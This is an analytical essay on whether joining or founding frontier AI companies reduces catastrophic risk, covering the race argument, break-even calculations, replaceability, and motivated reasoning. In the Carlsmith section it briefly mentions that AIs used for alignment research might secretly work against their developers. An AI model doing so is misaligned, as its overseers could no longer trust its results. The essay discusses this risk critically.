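The race argument depends on two claims, that nobody can prevent powerful AI forever and that abstaining would barely delay it. The first is fairly easy to believe, but the second is harder. A delay of a few years would give safety researchers more time, and Amodei thinks even one or two extra years, if developers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk.

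The history of language models gives critics some support. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but OpenAI bet heavily on making such models enormous. Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's leaders hesitated to commit comparable resources to large models and changed course only when ChatGPT frightened them. She writes that Chinese investors also waited for proof that the models could make money.

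A commenter in Samin's thread sees the same pattern in o1, the model OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Many researchers were already experimenting with the idea, but everyone poured resources into it only after a flashy demonstration. The commenter guesses that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. This can't be tested, but it does at least suggest that people who consider AI inevitable have often made it arrive sooner.

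Defenders reply that an earlier start may have been safer. If researchers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and whoever then tried scaling could have gone from weak systems to dangerous ones much faster. This is the worry about a "hardware overhang". Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that in hindsight the effect seemed real. He guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. But the language-model boom also led companies to order far more chips and build more data centres, which quickly restored some of the overhang that early scaling had used up.

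Stopping may be harder now than in 2019, because everyone has seen that the method works. Yet Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement to stop between a few companies could delay frontier development considerably, although the effect would probably shrink as rivals caught up.

Amodei's position combines two claims that are easy to confuse. In January 2026 he described the coming passage as "turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. In November he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. If a pause is only infeasible, he would presumably welcome one that somehow included everybody. If it is undesirable even then, much of his case rests on the benefits of AI and would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,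 Zvi asks him to say which he believes. Until he does, it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's strategy the race argument is meant to justify.

### How much care can change

Suppose there is an 80% chance that making powerful AI safe is easy enough for even a careless company, a 15% chance that it is so hard that every company would fail, and a 5% chance that only a careful company would succeed. The risk of catastrophe is then 20% if a careless company builds it first and 15% if a careful one does. Care changes the outcome only in the case of intermediate difficulty, so people who disagree about whether it matters who builds AI are often disagreeing about how likely that case is.

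Amodei must think there are many cases in which a developer's care decides the outcome. He writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Zvi calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, and agrees that ordinary safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts the same about much stronger systems without arguing for it. Samin thinks there are almost no cases in which care would decide the outcome. He writes that nobody at Anthropic can point to a credible technical plan for controlling a generally superhuman model, and that developers would have to get it right on the first try. One participant in his thread asked what difference it makes whether an AI from OpenAI or one from Anthropic kills everybody.

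The best answer to Samin is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Another commenter granted that two decades of failed alignment research show it isn't easy, but pointed out that capability research also failed for decades until hardware was powerful enough. This uncertainty makes it unreasonable to rule out that a developer's care could decide the outcome, but it doesn't make that likely.

A careful company may also become less careful over time. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* wrote that Anthropic's staff may well have integrity, but that it is "no match for the forces that they are being tested with". Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The company has also loosened some of its own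 safety commitments. So even people who trust Anthropic today should lower their estimate of how careful it will be when care matters most, which will probably also be when commercial pressure is greatest.

### What a place at the frontier buys

A company at the frontier can study the strongest models before anyone else. It can also show that a safeguard is affordable, and officials will listen when it calls for regulation. Amodei describes a more unusual form of influence. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people mention it. Zvi likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

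Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent example. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI almost immediately, as the Race to the Top predicts. But by December, Zvi thought the promise had been only partly kept. The companies had let evaluators in but had not given them an employee's full access, in part to protect intellectual property. Competitors may find it easier to match a promise than to carry out the most demanding parts of it.

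A company may not have to lead to have this influence. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Zvi emphasizes this concession and argues that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that the practices it calls the top are "woefully inadequate". If a company in second place has most of the influence and little of the blame for setting the pace, the race argument supports Anthropic following closely behind the leader, but it does not justify each new model that moves the frontier forward.

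Samin complains that Anthropic has used its influence badly. He alleges that it lobbied against making safety policies mandatory, that it mostly failed to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and that its lobbyists privately tell officials little more about extinction than OpenAI's do. He says he cannot give details of one of these meetings without exposing his source, so outsiders cannot check that claim. Anthropic's recent public position is much stronger. In November Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Whether any of these proposals become law will be better evidence than the essays of how much influence a company gains by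 working at the frontier.

### A break-even calculation

Even if all of this influence is real, a new company also adds to the race by giving its rivals a reason to release models sooner and test them less, and its discoveries help those rivals. Whether it removes more risk than it adds is easier to see with numbers.

Take the earlier figures of 20% for a careless leader and 15% for a careful one. Suppose a new careful company raises the chance that a careful company leads by 20 percentage points. It saves 20% of the 5-point difference, or 1 point of risk. If its entry also adds 2 points of risk through haste, whoever is leading, the world ends up 1 point worse off. In general the new company does good only if

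Careful developers reduce overall risk by trying to build advanced AI first if the reduction in risk from their effort is greater than the risk added by haste. That reduction is the increase in the chance that a careful developer leads, multiplied by the difference between the risk under a careless leader and the risk under a careful one.

With the figures above, the sign flips when haste adds exactly 1 point. It also flips if the other inputs change enough.

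| Difference between careless and careful | Increase in chance of a careful leader | Risk saved | Overall effect if haste adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 points | 1 point | 1 point more risk |
| 5 points | 40 points | 2 points | none |
| 10 points | 20 points | 2 points | none |
| 15 points | 20 points | 3 points | 1 point less risk |

The last row matches a defence of Anthropic in Samin's thread. A commenter asked readers to imagine an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if some other company does, and suggested that at least some of Anthropic's most influential employees think roughly this way. Someone objected that the argument also requires Anthropic to get there first and the other companies to then refrain from building their own. If being first determines the outcome only half the time, and a careless rival's system determines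 it otherwise, the saving falls from 3 points to 1.5 and the company is again doing harm.

Amodei could point out that the table leaves out the Race to the Top. Suppose a careful company would have led 30% of the time without the new entrant and leads 50% of the time with it. Under the original figures, the total risk rises from 18.5% to 19.5%. But if careless companies also follow the entrant's example and reduce their own risk from 20% to 18%, the total returns to 18.5%, so entry adds no risk overall. A slightly larger reduction would make entry worthwhile. For a company that is unlikely to lead, this effect on its rivals may be most of the benefit.

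Another commenter compared budgets. If the world spends $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety, a company that adds similar amounts to both speeds up safety proportionally far more. The commenter thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive with those budgets but die with $210 billion for capabilities and $1 billion for safety. That seems right if Anthropic's effect on capabilities is limited to what it spends. But the comparison leaves out that a single demonstration like ChatGPT or o1 can lead others to redirect many times its cost to capabilities.

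The inputs are also nearly impossible to measure. No company has ever built superintelligence, so there is no record of how often careful and careless ones fail. Estimating how much Anthropic changed the odds that the leading developer would be careful requires guessing what its employees would have done otherwise, and some would probably have made OpenAI or Google DeepMind more careful. Estimating how much it sped up the field depends on whether the same progress was inevitable, which is disputed, and the months lost must then be converted into percentage points of extinction risk. If each of the three inputs in the original example could be half or double the stated figure, the new company's overall effect could range from removing 3 points of risk to adding 3.75. Few people would claim to know any of these inputs to within a factor of two.

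This makes one demand in Samin's thread look unreasonable. A defender of Anthropic told critics to produce a numerical model showing that supporting the company was a bad bet, or admit that they were confused. No such model shows that it is a good bet either. The calculation is useful mainly because people have to say which input they disagree about. It also shows that being more careful than competitors is not enough reason to enter a race.

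Some critics think comparing total risk is the wrong calculation. One described an assassin who is going to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other yourself. He thought that killing would still be murder even though it saved a life, and that building an "extinction machine" was similarly out of bounds, however good the reasons looked at the time. His opponent replied that ordinary morality allows exceptions when others are already violating the rule, as it did for Allied soldiers in the Second World War. Another participant thought most of the public would riot if they understood what companies were doing, and that a promise to contribute less than others to the danger would not calm them. People who build AI because of the race argument impose a risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it. The argument might justify that, but only to someone who already thinks lowering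 the total risk is enough.

### Carlsmith's case for a company without a plan

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much more of the critics' case than most people who join frontier companies do. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote at length about how AI could seek power. He announced that he would help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it.

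He nevertheless judges Anthropic to be a net benefit in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Frontier companies can do valuable things that others mostly can't, such as demonstrating frightening behaviour in the newest models or switching a large amount of AI labour to alignment research at the right time. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He sees weaknesses in this thought experiment, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world, and concentrating so many safety researchers at one company may itself be harmful. He also distrusts any account in which Anthropic does good by making choices that would cripple its business.

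He is more confident that nobody has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows, which he spent much of a year writing up, is to get lucky or to use AIs weaker than superintelligence to solve alignment in time. Those AIs might be faulty or secretly work against their developers, and researchers would have to check the results under great commercial and political pressure. He thinks a prudent civilisation would not let any company try.

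Carlsmith therefore rejects the reason Amodei puts first. He doesn't think cures for diseases and economic growth currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and he suspects that even a selfish person would do better to wait a few years for safety research to advance. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else might build it instead. He adds that people can abuse this justification, for instance by saying that others will build it anyway and that they themselves would like to be involved. If the other builders agreed to stop, Carlsmith's case for developing superintelligence now would disappear, while Amodei's might not.

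That leaves him open to the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version of this game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. AI companies are arguably in the same position, since each has a reason to race but all would be safer if none did. Some decision theorists argue that people who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. On this view, Anthropic should stop racing, because that is the policy it wants all the companies to follow.

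Carlsmith answers that the companies don't all reason alike. Some competitors and potential entrants profess values and intentions that suggest they would develop frontier AI whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the way the objection requires, so Anthropic cannot bring about a general halt by deciding as though it were choosing for them too.

An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the risk is 5% if everybody holds back, 20% if everybody races, and 25% if the careful company holds back while others race. If x is the probability that all the others hold back when the careful company does, holding back is safer when

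5x + 25(1 − x) < 20, or x > 25%.

A careful company that stops might reasonably hope that a single like-minded rival would stop too. If it has three rivals, and each would independently follow half the time, the chance that all three do is only 12.5%, and the careful company should keep going. If any rival is certain to race, the chance is zero.

This is a good answer to the argument from correlated choices, but there are other ways to influence a rival. A participant in Samin's thread asked when anybody had last shut down a business with billions in profits because it might cause human extinction, and predicted that such a closure would frighten the public and other companies' employees into taking the danger seriously. Others doubted it would change much. A careful company could also offer to stop if its rivals do, and would lose little if they refused. Carlsmith wants Anthropic to be ready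 to support such a halt, enforced on everyone, until developers understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. Amodei's call for coordinated limits on speed is weaker, because he still wants development to continue.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race on its own at some point and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time. The race argument gives it little help in deciding when to stop, because a company can almost always point to a less careful rival. Unless a company decides beforehand what would make it stop, it can keep using the same argument at any level of risk.

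## "If I don't, someone else will": the individual's choice of job

If a researcher declines an offer from a frontier company, the company will probably hire someone else. She could therefore believe that the company endangers everyone and still doubt that her refusal would make anyone safer. This is the race argument on a smaller scale, where it is often more plausible because a company can replace one engineer far more easily than the world could replace OpenAI.

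### What a replacement changes

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. It matters because of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that her work would add H to the risk of catastrophe, that a replacement's work would add R, and that the company would find a replacement with probability q. By taking the job she then adds

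H − qR.

Some made-up cases, in arbitrary units of risk, show how much the answer varies.

| Person | Risk from her work | Risk from a replacement's work | Chance of a replacement | Risk she adds by taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with many close rivals | 10 | 9.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Senior researcher with a weaker rival | 100 | 60 | 100% | 40 |
| Senior researcher whose post would be hard to fill | 100 | 60 | 25% | 85 |
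| Reluctant researcher with a keener rival | 10 | 15 | 100% | −5 |

Replaceability also reduces the good a person can claim. If a safety researcher lowers the risk by 10 units and the runner-up for her job would have lowered it by 9.5, she has made a difference of only half a unit. So an engineer can't excuse the harm in her work by saying that anyone could do it and then take full credit for the good. She can consistently claim both only if her replacement would match her skill but care less about safety. That may be true of her replacement, but she needs some evidence for it.

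The formula leaves out what she and the runner-up would each do otherwise. If she takes the job, the runner-up can work elsewhere, possibly at another frontier company. If she declines and the company hires from a competitor, the competitor has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company. The chain ends when someone joins from outside the field or a job stays empty, so her refusal may have its effect at a company she never applied to.

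### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague approached George partly because this other man alarms him.

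Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would say that George should clearly accept, because his family would gain and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what others do, and that utilitarianism cannot account for this. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Williams found it absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would increase overall welfare. George stood to lose what Williams called his integrity.

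Even a committed utilitarian, who can dismiss this, should hesitate before applying the example to AI. George does good only by being less zealous than his rival. A frontier company is unlikely to keep a pre-training researcher who works that way, and one who works as well as the person she displaced does not slow development. Any benefit has to come from something else, such as what she says in meetings or what she would refuse to do. George's colleague also knows who will get the job if George declines it. Real candidates seldom know this, and a recruiter who tells them has an interest in getting them to accept.

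### Glover on making no difference

Two years after Williams, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People use those words to make two claims. One is that their share of a harm is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Troubled by what they have done, they return the next week and each take a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

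This is a good reply to an engineer who says she is only one of several thousand employees, but a weaker reply to the claim that someone else would take the job if she didn't. Glover thought this second claim could hold, but that people accept it too easily because they overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others.

Side effects can also count in favour of taking part. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told them that other Western countries would happily fill the gap, with fewer scruples and less respect for humanitarian law. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) connect his remark with Glover's analysis and suspect that such side effects are often mere excuses. Johnson's argument has the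 same form as the one George's colleague made, and as the one safety-minded people make for joining a frontier company. It could be true in any of these cases, but in each case the person making it also benefits.

### People who are hard to replace

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

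This excuse fits Hinton poorly. He worked on neural networks for decades while much of the field thought they led nowhere, so few equally good people were waiting to take his place. Others were working on similar ideas, and somebody would probably have made the same discoveries eventually, but perhaps years later. If Hinton brought the field forward by five years, that matters a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs time. Hinton himself called this argument an excuse, which suggests that he didn't think it fully justified what he did.

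Companies don't behave as if their best researchers were replaceable. Altman said in 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the reported price of Google's deal with Mechanize was very high for a start-up of about 35 people. These sums don't measure a researcher's effect on the world. A company may pay so much partly to keep a researcher away from a competitor, and if she would work at a frontier company anyway, which one she chooses affects the field's pace much less than leaving the field would. But a company wouldn't pay $100 million for a researcher if the next-best candidate were nearly as good.

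The excuse also assumes that the company has a fixed number of posts. Some employers instead hire everyone they can find above a certain standard. If a qualified person turns down such an employer, nobody takes her place, because the company would have hired the next candidate anyway. This may be the more accurate description for specialists in training very large models, who are rare.

Senior researchers probably also have the most influence over how a company treats safety, so they may do more good as well as more harm. They can still defend taking the job, but they need to show that the good outweighs the harm, and it isn't enough for them to say that someone else would take it.

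### What the excuse does in experiments

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would have done the same thing. The best-known study, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), gave participants a choice between saving a mouse and receiving money. Some decided alone, while others bargained in a market over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they struck a deal. According to the summary in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman), 45.9% of those who decided alone were willing to kill the mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market with several buyers and sellers.

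But this experiment is a poor test of the idea. Each trader could trade only once, so in every pair that struck a deal, at least one person could have reduced the number of deaths by refusing, and the excuse that someone else would have done it was mostly false. The traders also had repeated chances to kill a mouse, while people who decided alone chose only once. Ziegler and colleagues cite a later study in which the gap between the groups disappeared once both chose repeatedly.

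Falk, Neuber and Szech ran a more direct test with 252 people, mostly students at Bonn. 124 of them decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member chose whether to take €10 without knowing what the others had chosen. If at least one member took the money, all eight mice died. A person who expected one of the other seven to take the money could therefore conclude that refusing would not save any mice.

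Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. With a p-value of 0.04, the mouse result would be fairly weak evidence by itself. But the experimenters found a larger gap when they replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. In that version, 39.7% took the money when deciding alone and 58.3% did in groups. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and barely changed among people deciding alone.

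Falk and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Count the pleasure of receiving €10 as 1, let c be how bad a person would feel about the deaths in the same units, and let p be the probability that her choice decides the matter. By refusing she gives up the €10 for certain and prevents the deaths with probability p, so someone who cares only about consequences takes the money when

pc ≤ 1, or c ≤ 1/p.

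A participant who is certain to be decisive takes the €10 only if the deaths bother her no more than losing €10 would. If she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being decisive, she takes it even if they bother her as much as losing €100 would. Consistent with this pattern, participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive were much more likely to take the money.

Participants weren't conveniently deceiving themselves that refusing would make no difference, since many overestimated the chance that it would. If 41.4% of people refuse, the chance that all seven of the others refuse is about 0.2%, yet about half of the participants put it above 10%. In the charity version, uninvolved observers gave similar estimates. The excuse was accurate for nearly everyone who used it. Every mouse in the group condition died, while 54% survived when people decided alone. This is the most useful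 result for thinking about AI companies, because it shows that each member of a group can be right that refusing would change nothing, while together they cause something that most of them would have paid to prevent.

Of the participants in the mouse groups who were sure their choice made no difference, 17.9% still turned down the money.

In a version of the charity experiment where people chose one after another, almost everyone took the money once someone earlier in the line had destroyed the donation. A researcher who joins a frontier company today is closer to the end of that line than OpenAI's founders were in 2015. The comparison is imperfect because a donation can be destroyed only once, whereas each new capability researcher may add a little more risk.

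Ziegler and colleagues found an even stronger effect in a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each trader could trade only one unit, 16% attempted the trades that brought almost no profit, compared with 83% when anyone could step in and supply the entire market. The experimenters also told some traders that many people had been active in an earlier session, and those traders became more active. This suggests that the belief that others would trade anyway was a cause and not just an excuse given afterwards. Holzmann's (2026) dissertation reports a similar effect in a survey experiment about carbon emissions.

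Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* that a clear social norm may limit the excuse's effect. In a 2017 version of the study, they stated the result more firmly, reporting that participants didn't use the excuse if a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly if there was no such norm. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine market, where traders considered the trades inappropriate and made them anyway. Perhaps a norm restrains people in a single decision but stops working when they see others profit from ignoring it, though neither study establishes that.

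If norms do help, the excuse should be especially tempting in frontier AI, because the people around a prospective employee disagree about whether the job is shameful, harmless or admirable. The comparison with the mouse experiment is limited, though, because many people who join AI companies think they are reducing the danger, while participants who accepted €10 in exchange for a mouse's death had no argument that this helped mice. An experiment with mice can't test whether those employees are right.

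### "Someone less qualified will"

A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that if a safety-minded person declines a job at a frontier company, someone less skilled and less motivated towards safety will take it. The commenter would probably extend this to capability jobs, partly because capability staff see more of what a company is developing and could warn the public. Colleagues may also find it easier to dismiss a safety specialist who talks about extinction than a worried engineer.

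Someone worried about AI risk can cite both her skill and her influence as reasons to take a safety job herself, but in capability work the two conflict. A less skilled replacement would advance the models more slowly, which she should want if she fears them. The argument for taking the job therefore depends entirely on her influence, and she must do enough good by raising concerns to outweigh the extra progress her skill brings.

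Ellen rejects the individual calculation. He compares refusing such jobs to a protest, which works better when many people turn up. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, he argues, a community would learn that the work was harmful and might begin to restrict it. He would rather see less talented, sketchy-looking people join the companies. In roughly the same way, eight people who had agreed to refuse would have saved all the mice. But his plan depends on how much of the talent belongs to that community. If most good candidates have never heard of 80,000 Hours, a boycott would mainly remove people who worry about AI risk from the companies.

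A staff member replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a frontier company could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety, and that 80,000 Hours' published advice set out the considerations at length. Ellen answered that many people go straight from its job board to the application without reading that advice. The organisation removed one of the listings he had complained about, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

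### Drake Thomas and the tobacco comparison

Drake Thomas is one of the few people doing capability work who have given a probability that their own job is a disaster. In an online discussion about whether employees of AI companies are evil, he wrote that he works on capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks it reduces existential risk on net. He put the chance that this is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. He thought capability work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

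A 25% chance of being badly wrong doesn't make his choice irrational. If B is the average benefit in the cases where he is right and C the average harm in the cases where he is wrong, the job does good on balance when

0.75B > 0.25C, or C < 3B.

So he has to believe that the harm if he is wrong would be less than three times the benefit if he is right. He calls the possible harm immense, so the benefit he hopes for must be very large too. His view also depends heavily on Anthropic being better than its competitors. If it isn't, his job looks much like the ones he criticises.

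Thomas wrote that working at an AI company involves a smaller failure of moral character than working at a tobacco company, although the effects could be much worse. A critic called this special pleading, writing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. The critic argued that AI workers feel better about themselves mainly because society has had decades to stigmatise tobacco and has only just begun to stigmatise AI. The critic added that AI researchers can't plead ignorance, since they have heard the arguments and their own chief executives acknowledge the danger.

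The critic has the stronger case on expected deaths. Even a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or a century of deaths from tobacco. But both figures are totals for whole industries and don't measure how much a single employee adds.

Thomas agreed that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one at a tobacco company, and that someone who shared the critic's beliefs would show worse character by taking the AI job. He also thought it reasonable to accuse many AI employees of something like negligence or wilful ignorance. But he argued against judging people's character by the consequences of beliefs they don't hold, giving the example of people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, whom he did not consider unusually evil. He thought most people would fail in the same way by default. Another participant replied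 that most people don't, because they never take work with so much power over others, and that anyone clever enough to find positions of power has a duty to use them well.

Thomas's defence works for employees who have honestly concluded that the danger is small. It is weaker for people who accept the concern, because they hold most of the beliefs that Thomas says would make doing the job a serious failure. They also have to rely on the belief that their own work helps.

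### Net positive or best available

Even if Thomas's work does help, he might do more good elsewhere. When he offered advice to people considering capability jobs at Anthropic, a commenter asked whether the most relevant question was which job was best for them. The commenter guessed that Thomas's work was good for the world but probably not his best choice in the long run. The commenter thought capability work at Anthropic made sense for an altruistic person only if she was unusually suited to it compared with other altruistic people, perhaps in the top 10 or 20%.

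The two tests can easily give different results. If someone could lower the risk by 1 unit doing capability work at Anthropic, or by 3 units at a government testing body, the Anthropic job is net positive, but taking it means giving up 2 units of risk reduction. The case for the government job is even stronger if another equally careful person wants the Anthropic job and nobody else can do the government one.

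Thomas agreed that a job being net positive isn't enough reason to take it, but argued that the stakes are so large that a net-positive job will often beat many of the alternatives. The commenter accepted this for alternatives in general, but not for the best few that someone could find by spending several days thinking and talking to people. The user Raemon suggested that everyone should have at least three plans they really believe in, including one very different from their current job, to guard against inertia and motivated reasoning. Thomas said he had seriously considered his alternatives when he accepted the offer but had done much less of this since, arguably too little, and suspected he didn't quite meet Raemon's standard.

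For most people the "best available" test is more demanding than the "net positive" test, but it can be more lenient for employees at bad companies. A person with no way of reducing the risk elsewhere might pass it with a job that does only slight good. The "net positive" test guards against doing harm because every alternative looks worse. Thomas said he cared about that as well, and wanted his direct work to do more good than harm even if indirect effects, such as the skills he gained, might make up for any net harm.

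### Carlsmith on good work at a harmful company

Carlsmith thinks a person may be right to work even at a company that does more harm than good. He bases his decision about working at Anthropic on whether his own work there would do good, so whether the company is a net benefit is "not a decisive crux" for him. He knows safety-focused people at institutions that he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

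He acknowledges the main objection, which is that a new employee by default strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, so if the company does harm, she should expect to add to it. He answers that her own work can do enough good to outweigh this harm, though she has to look at the particular case and adjust for her biases. Even then, the job could be wrong for reasons other than its consequences, or because her choice is part of a pattern that many similar people will follow. He doesn't try to settle those questions, and relies instead on a strong intuition that at least some people he knows at AI companies, such as Hubinger and his Anthropic colleague Ethan Perez, are right to work there.

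A critic who thinks Hubinger and Perez should resign will not share the intuition, so it can do little to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. The examples also limit what the intuition could support, because a safety researcher can plausibly push against the direction of a harmful company, while a pre-training researcher's job is to move the company faster in the direction it has chosen. Thomas's defence of his own job, unlike Carlsmith's, therefore requires Anthropic to be good for the world.

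The objection still has some force against safety staff. Respected safety researchers make it easier for a company to recruit other idealistic people and to reassure customers and officials. Carlsmith worries that his move to Anthropic will signal more approval of the company than he feels, and he published his reservations partly to correct that. Few new employees publish their doubts at length, and most outsiders will notice only that another person who fears AI has decided to work there.

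## Motivated reasoning before the decision

A candidate for a job at Anthropic has to estimate for herself how much good she would do there and how much worse the person hired in her place would be. She often does this while holding an offer of more money than she has ever earned. If she wants the job, she may overestimate the good she would do, even while trying hard to be honest.

### How a wish shapes a conclusion

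Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished the wish to reach an accurate answer from the wish to reach a particular one. People with the second wish still try to be rational, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But the wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference they look for, and they don't realise that a different wish might have led them to an equally convincing case for the opposite conclusion.

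Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what he says. He also needs an argument for it, whereas a wishful thinker believes something just because it would be nice. An honest error can be as large as a motivated one, but the person would have made it even if his interests had favored the opposite conclusion.

The bias can begin with the search for evidence. In two experiments that Kunda helped run, students led to see introversion as desirable recalled more examples of their own introverted behaviour, and did so faster, than students led to prefer extraversion. A candidate who hopes to join Anthropic might find it easier to remember the times the company gave up revenue for safety than the times it loosened a commitment.

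People also demand more of unwelcome evidence. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has said, roughly, that we ask whether we can believe a conclusion we like but whether we must believe one we dislike.

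People can stop looking for evidence once they have an answer they like. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 by having students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant a higher risk of pancreatic disease took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it was good news. A candidate who reads three essays against frontier companies, then one good reply, and accepts a job offer from one that evening may have stopped looking for the same reason, or she may have found the reply convincing.

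Psychologists argued for years about whether people need a motive to reach flattering conclusions. Sceptics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach them just because they fitted what they already believed. A researcher who joins OpenAI may have been more optimistic than her friends long before anyone offered her a job. The caffeine study answers the general objection fairly well, because the men presumably had much the same prior beliefs as the women but no reason to resist. But it can't show which explanation is right for a particular researcher.

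The effects are also limited. Extraverts who had been told that introversion was better described themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda concluded that people believe what they want only as far as reason permits. Motivated reasoning therefore better explains how someone goes from 45% to 55% confidence that a job would do good than how someone who thinks the job is monstrous ends up taking it.

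Careful thought doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. In one experiment, participants who had reason to dislike a study on caffeine could tell the strong parts of its method from the weak ones, but still rated all of them lower than other participants did. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that researchers have found the same tendency in expert scientists evaluating evidence. He adds that anyone who sees motivated reasoning only in opponents is probably doing it too. His warning applies to critics of AI companies, whose friends and donors may also prefer one answer.

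### Why unmeasurable inputs leave room for it

The break-even calculation for the race argument shows how little bias it takes to change the conclusion. In the original example, a new careful company raises the chance of a careful leader by 20 percentage points, and a careful leader is 5 points safer than a careless one. This lowers the overall risk by 1 point, but haste adds 2 points, so the world ends up 1 point worse off.

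Now suppose that someone who would like to work there is slightly generous at each step. She raises the first two figures by a quarter and lowers the third by a quarter:

25% × 6.25 points = 1.56 points saved, against 1.5 points added.

On her figures, the company now does a little good. Nobody can claim to know the true values to within a factor of two, so a colleague checking any one of her three figures would find nothing to object to. But the errors all favor the company, so they multiply. Somebody who disliked the company could just as easily shift the figures the other way and find that it did nearly twice as much harm as in the original example.

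People discover their mistakes when they can measure the inputs to a decision. An engineer who wants a bridge to be cheap will still find out how much load the steel can bear, but a researcher who is wrong about whether her presence at OpenAI makes extinction less likely may never learn of her error.

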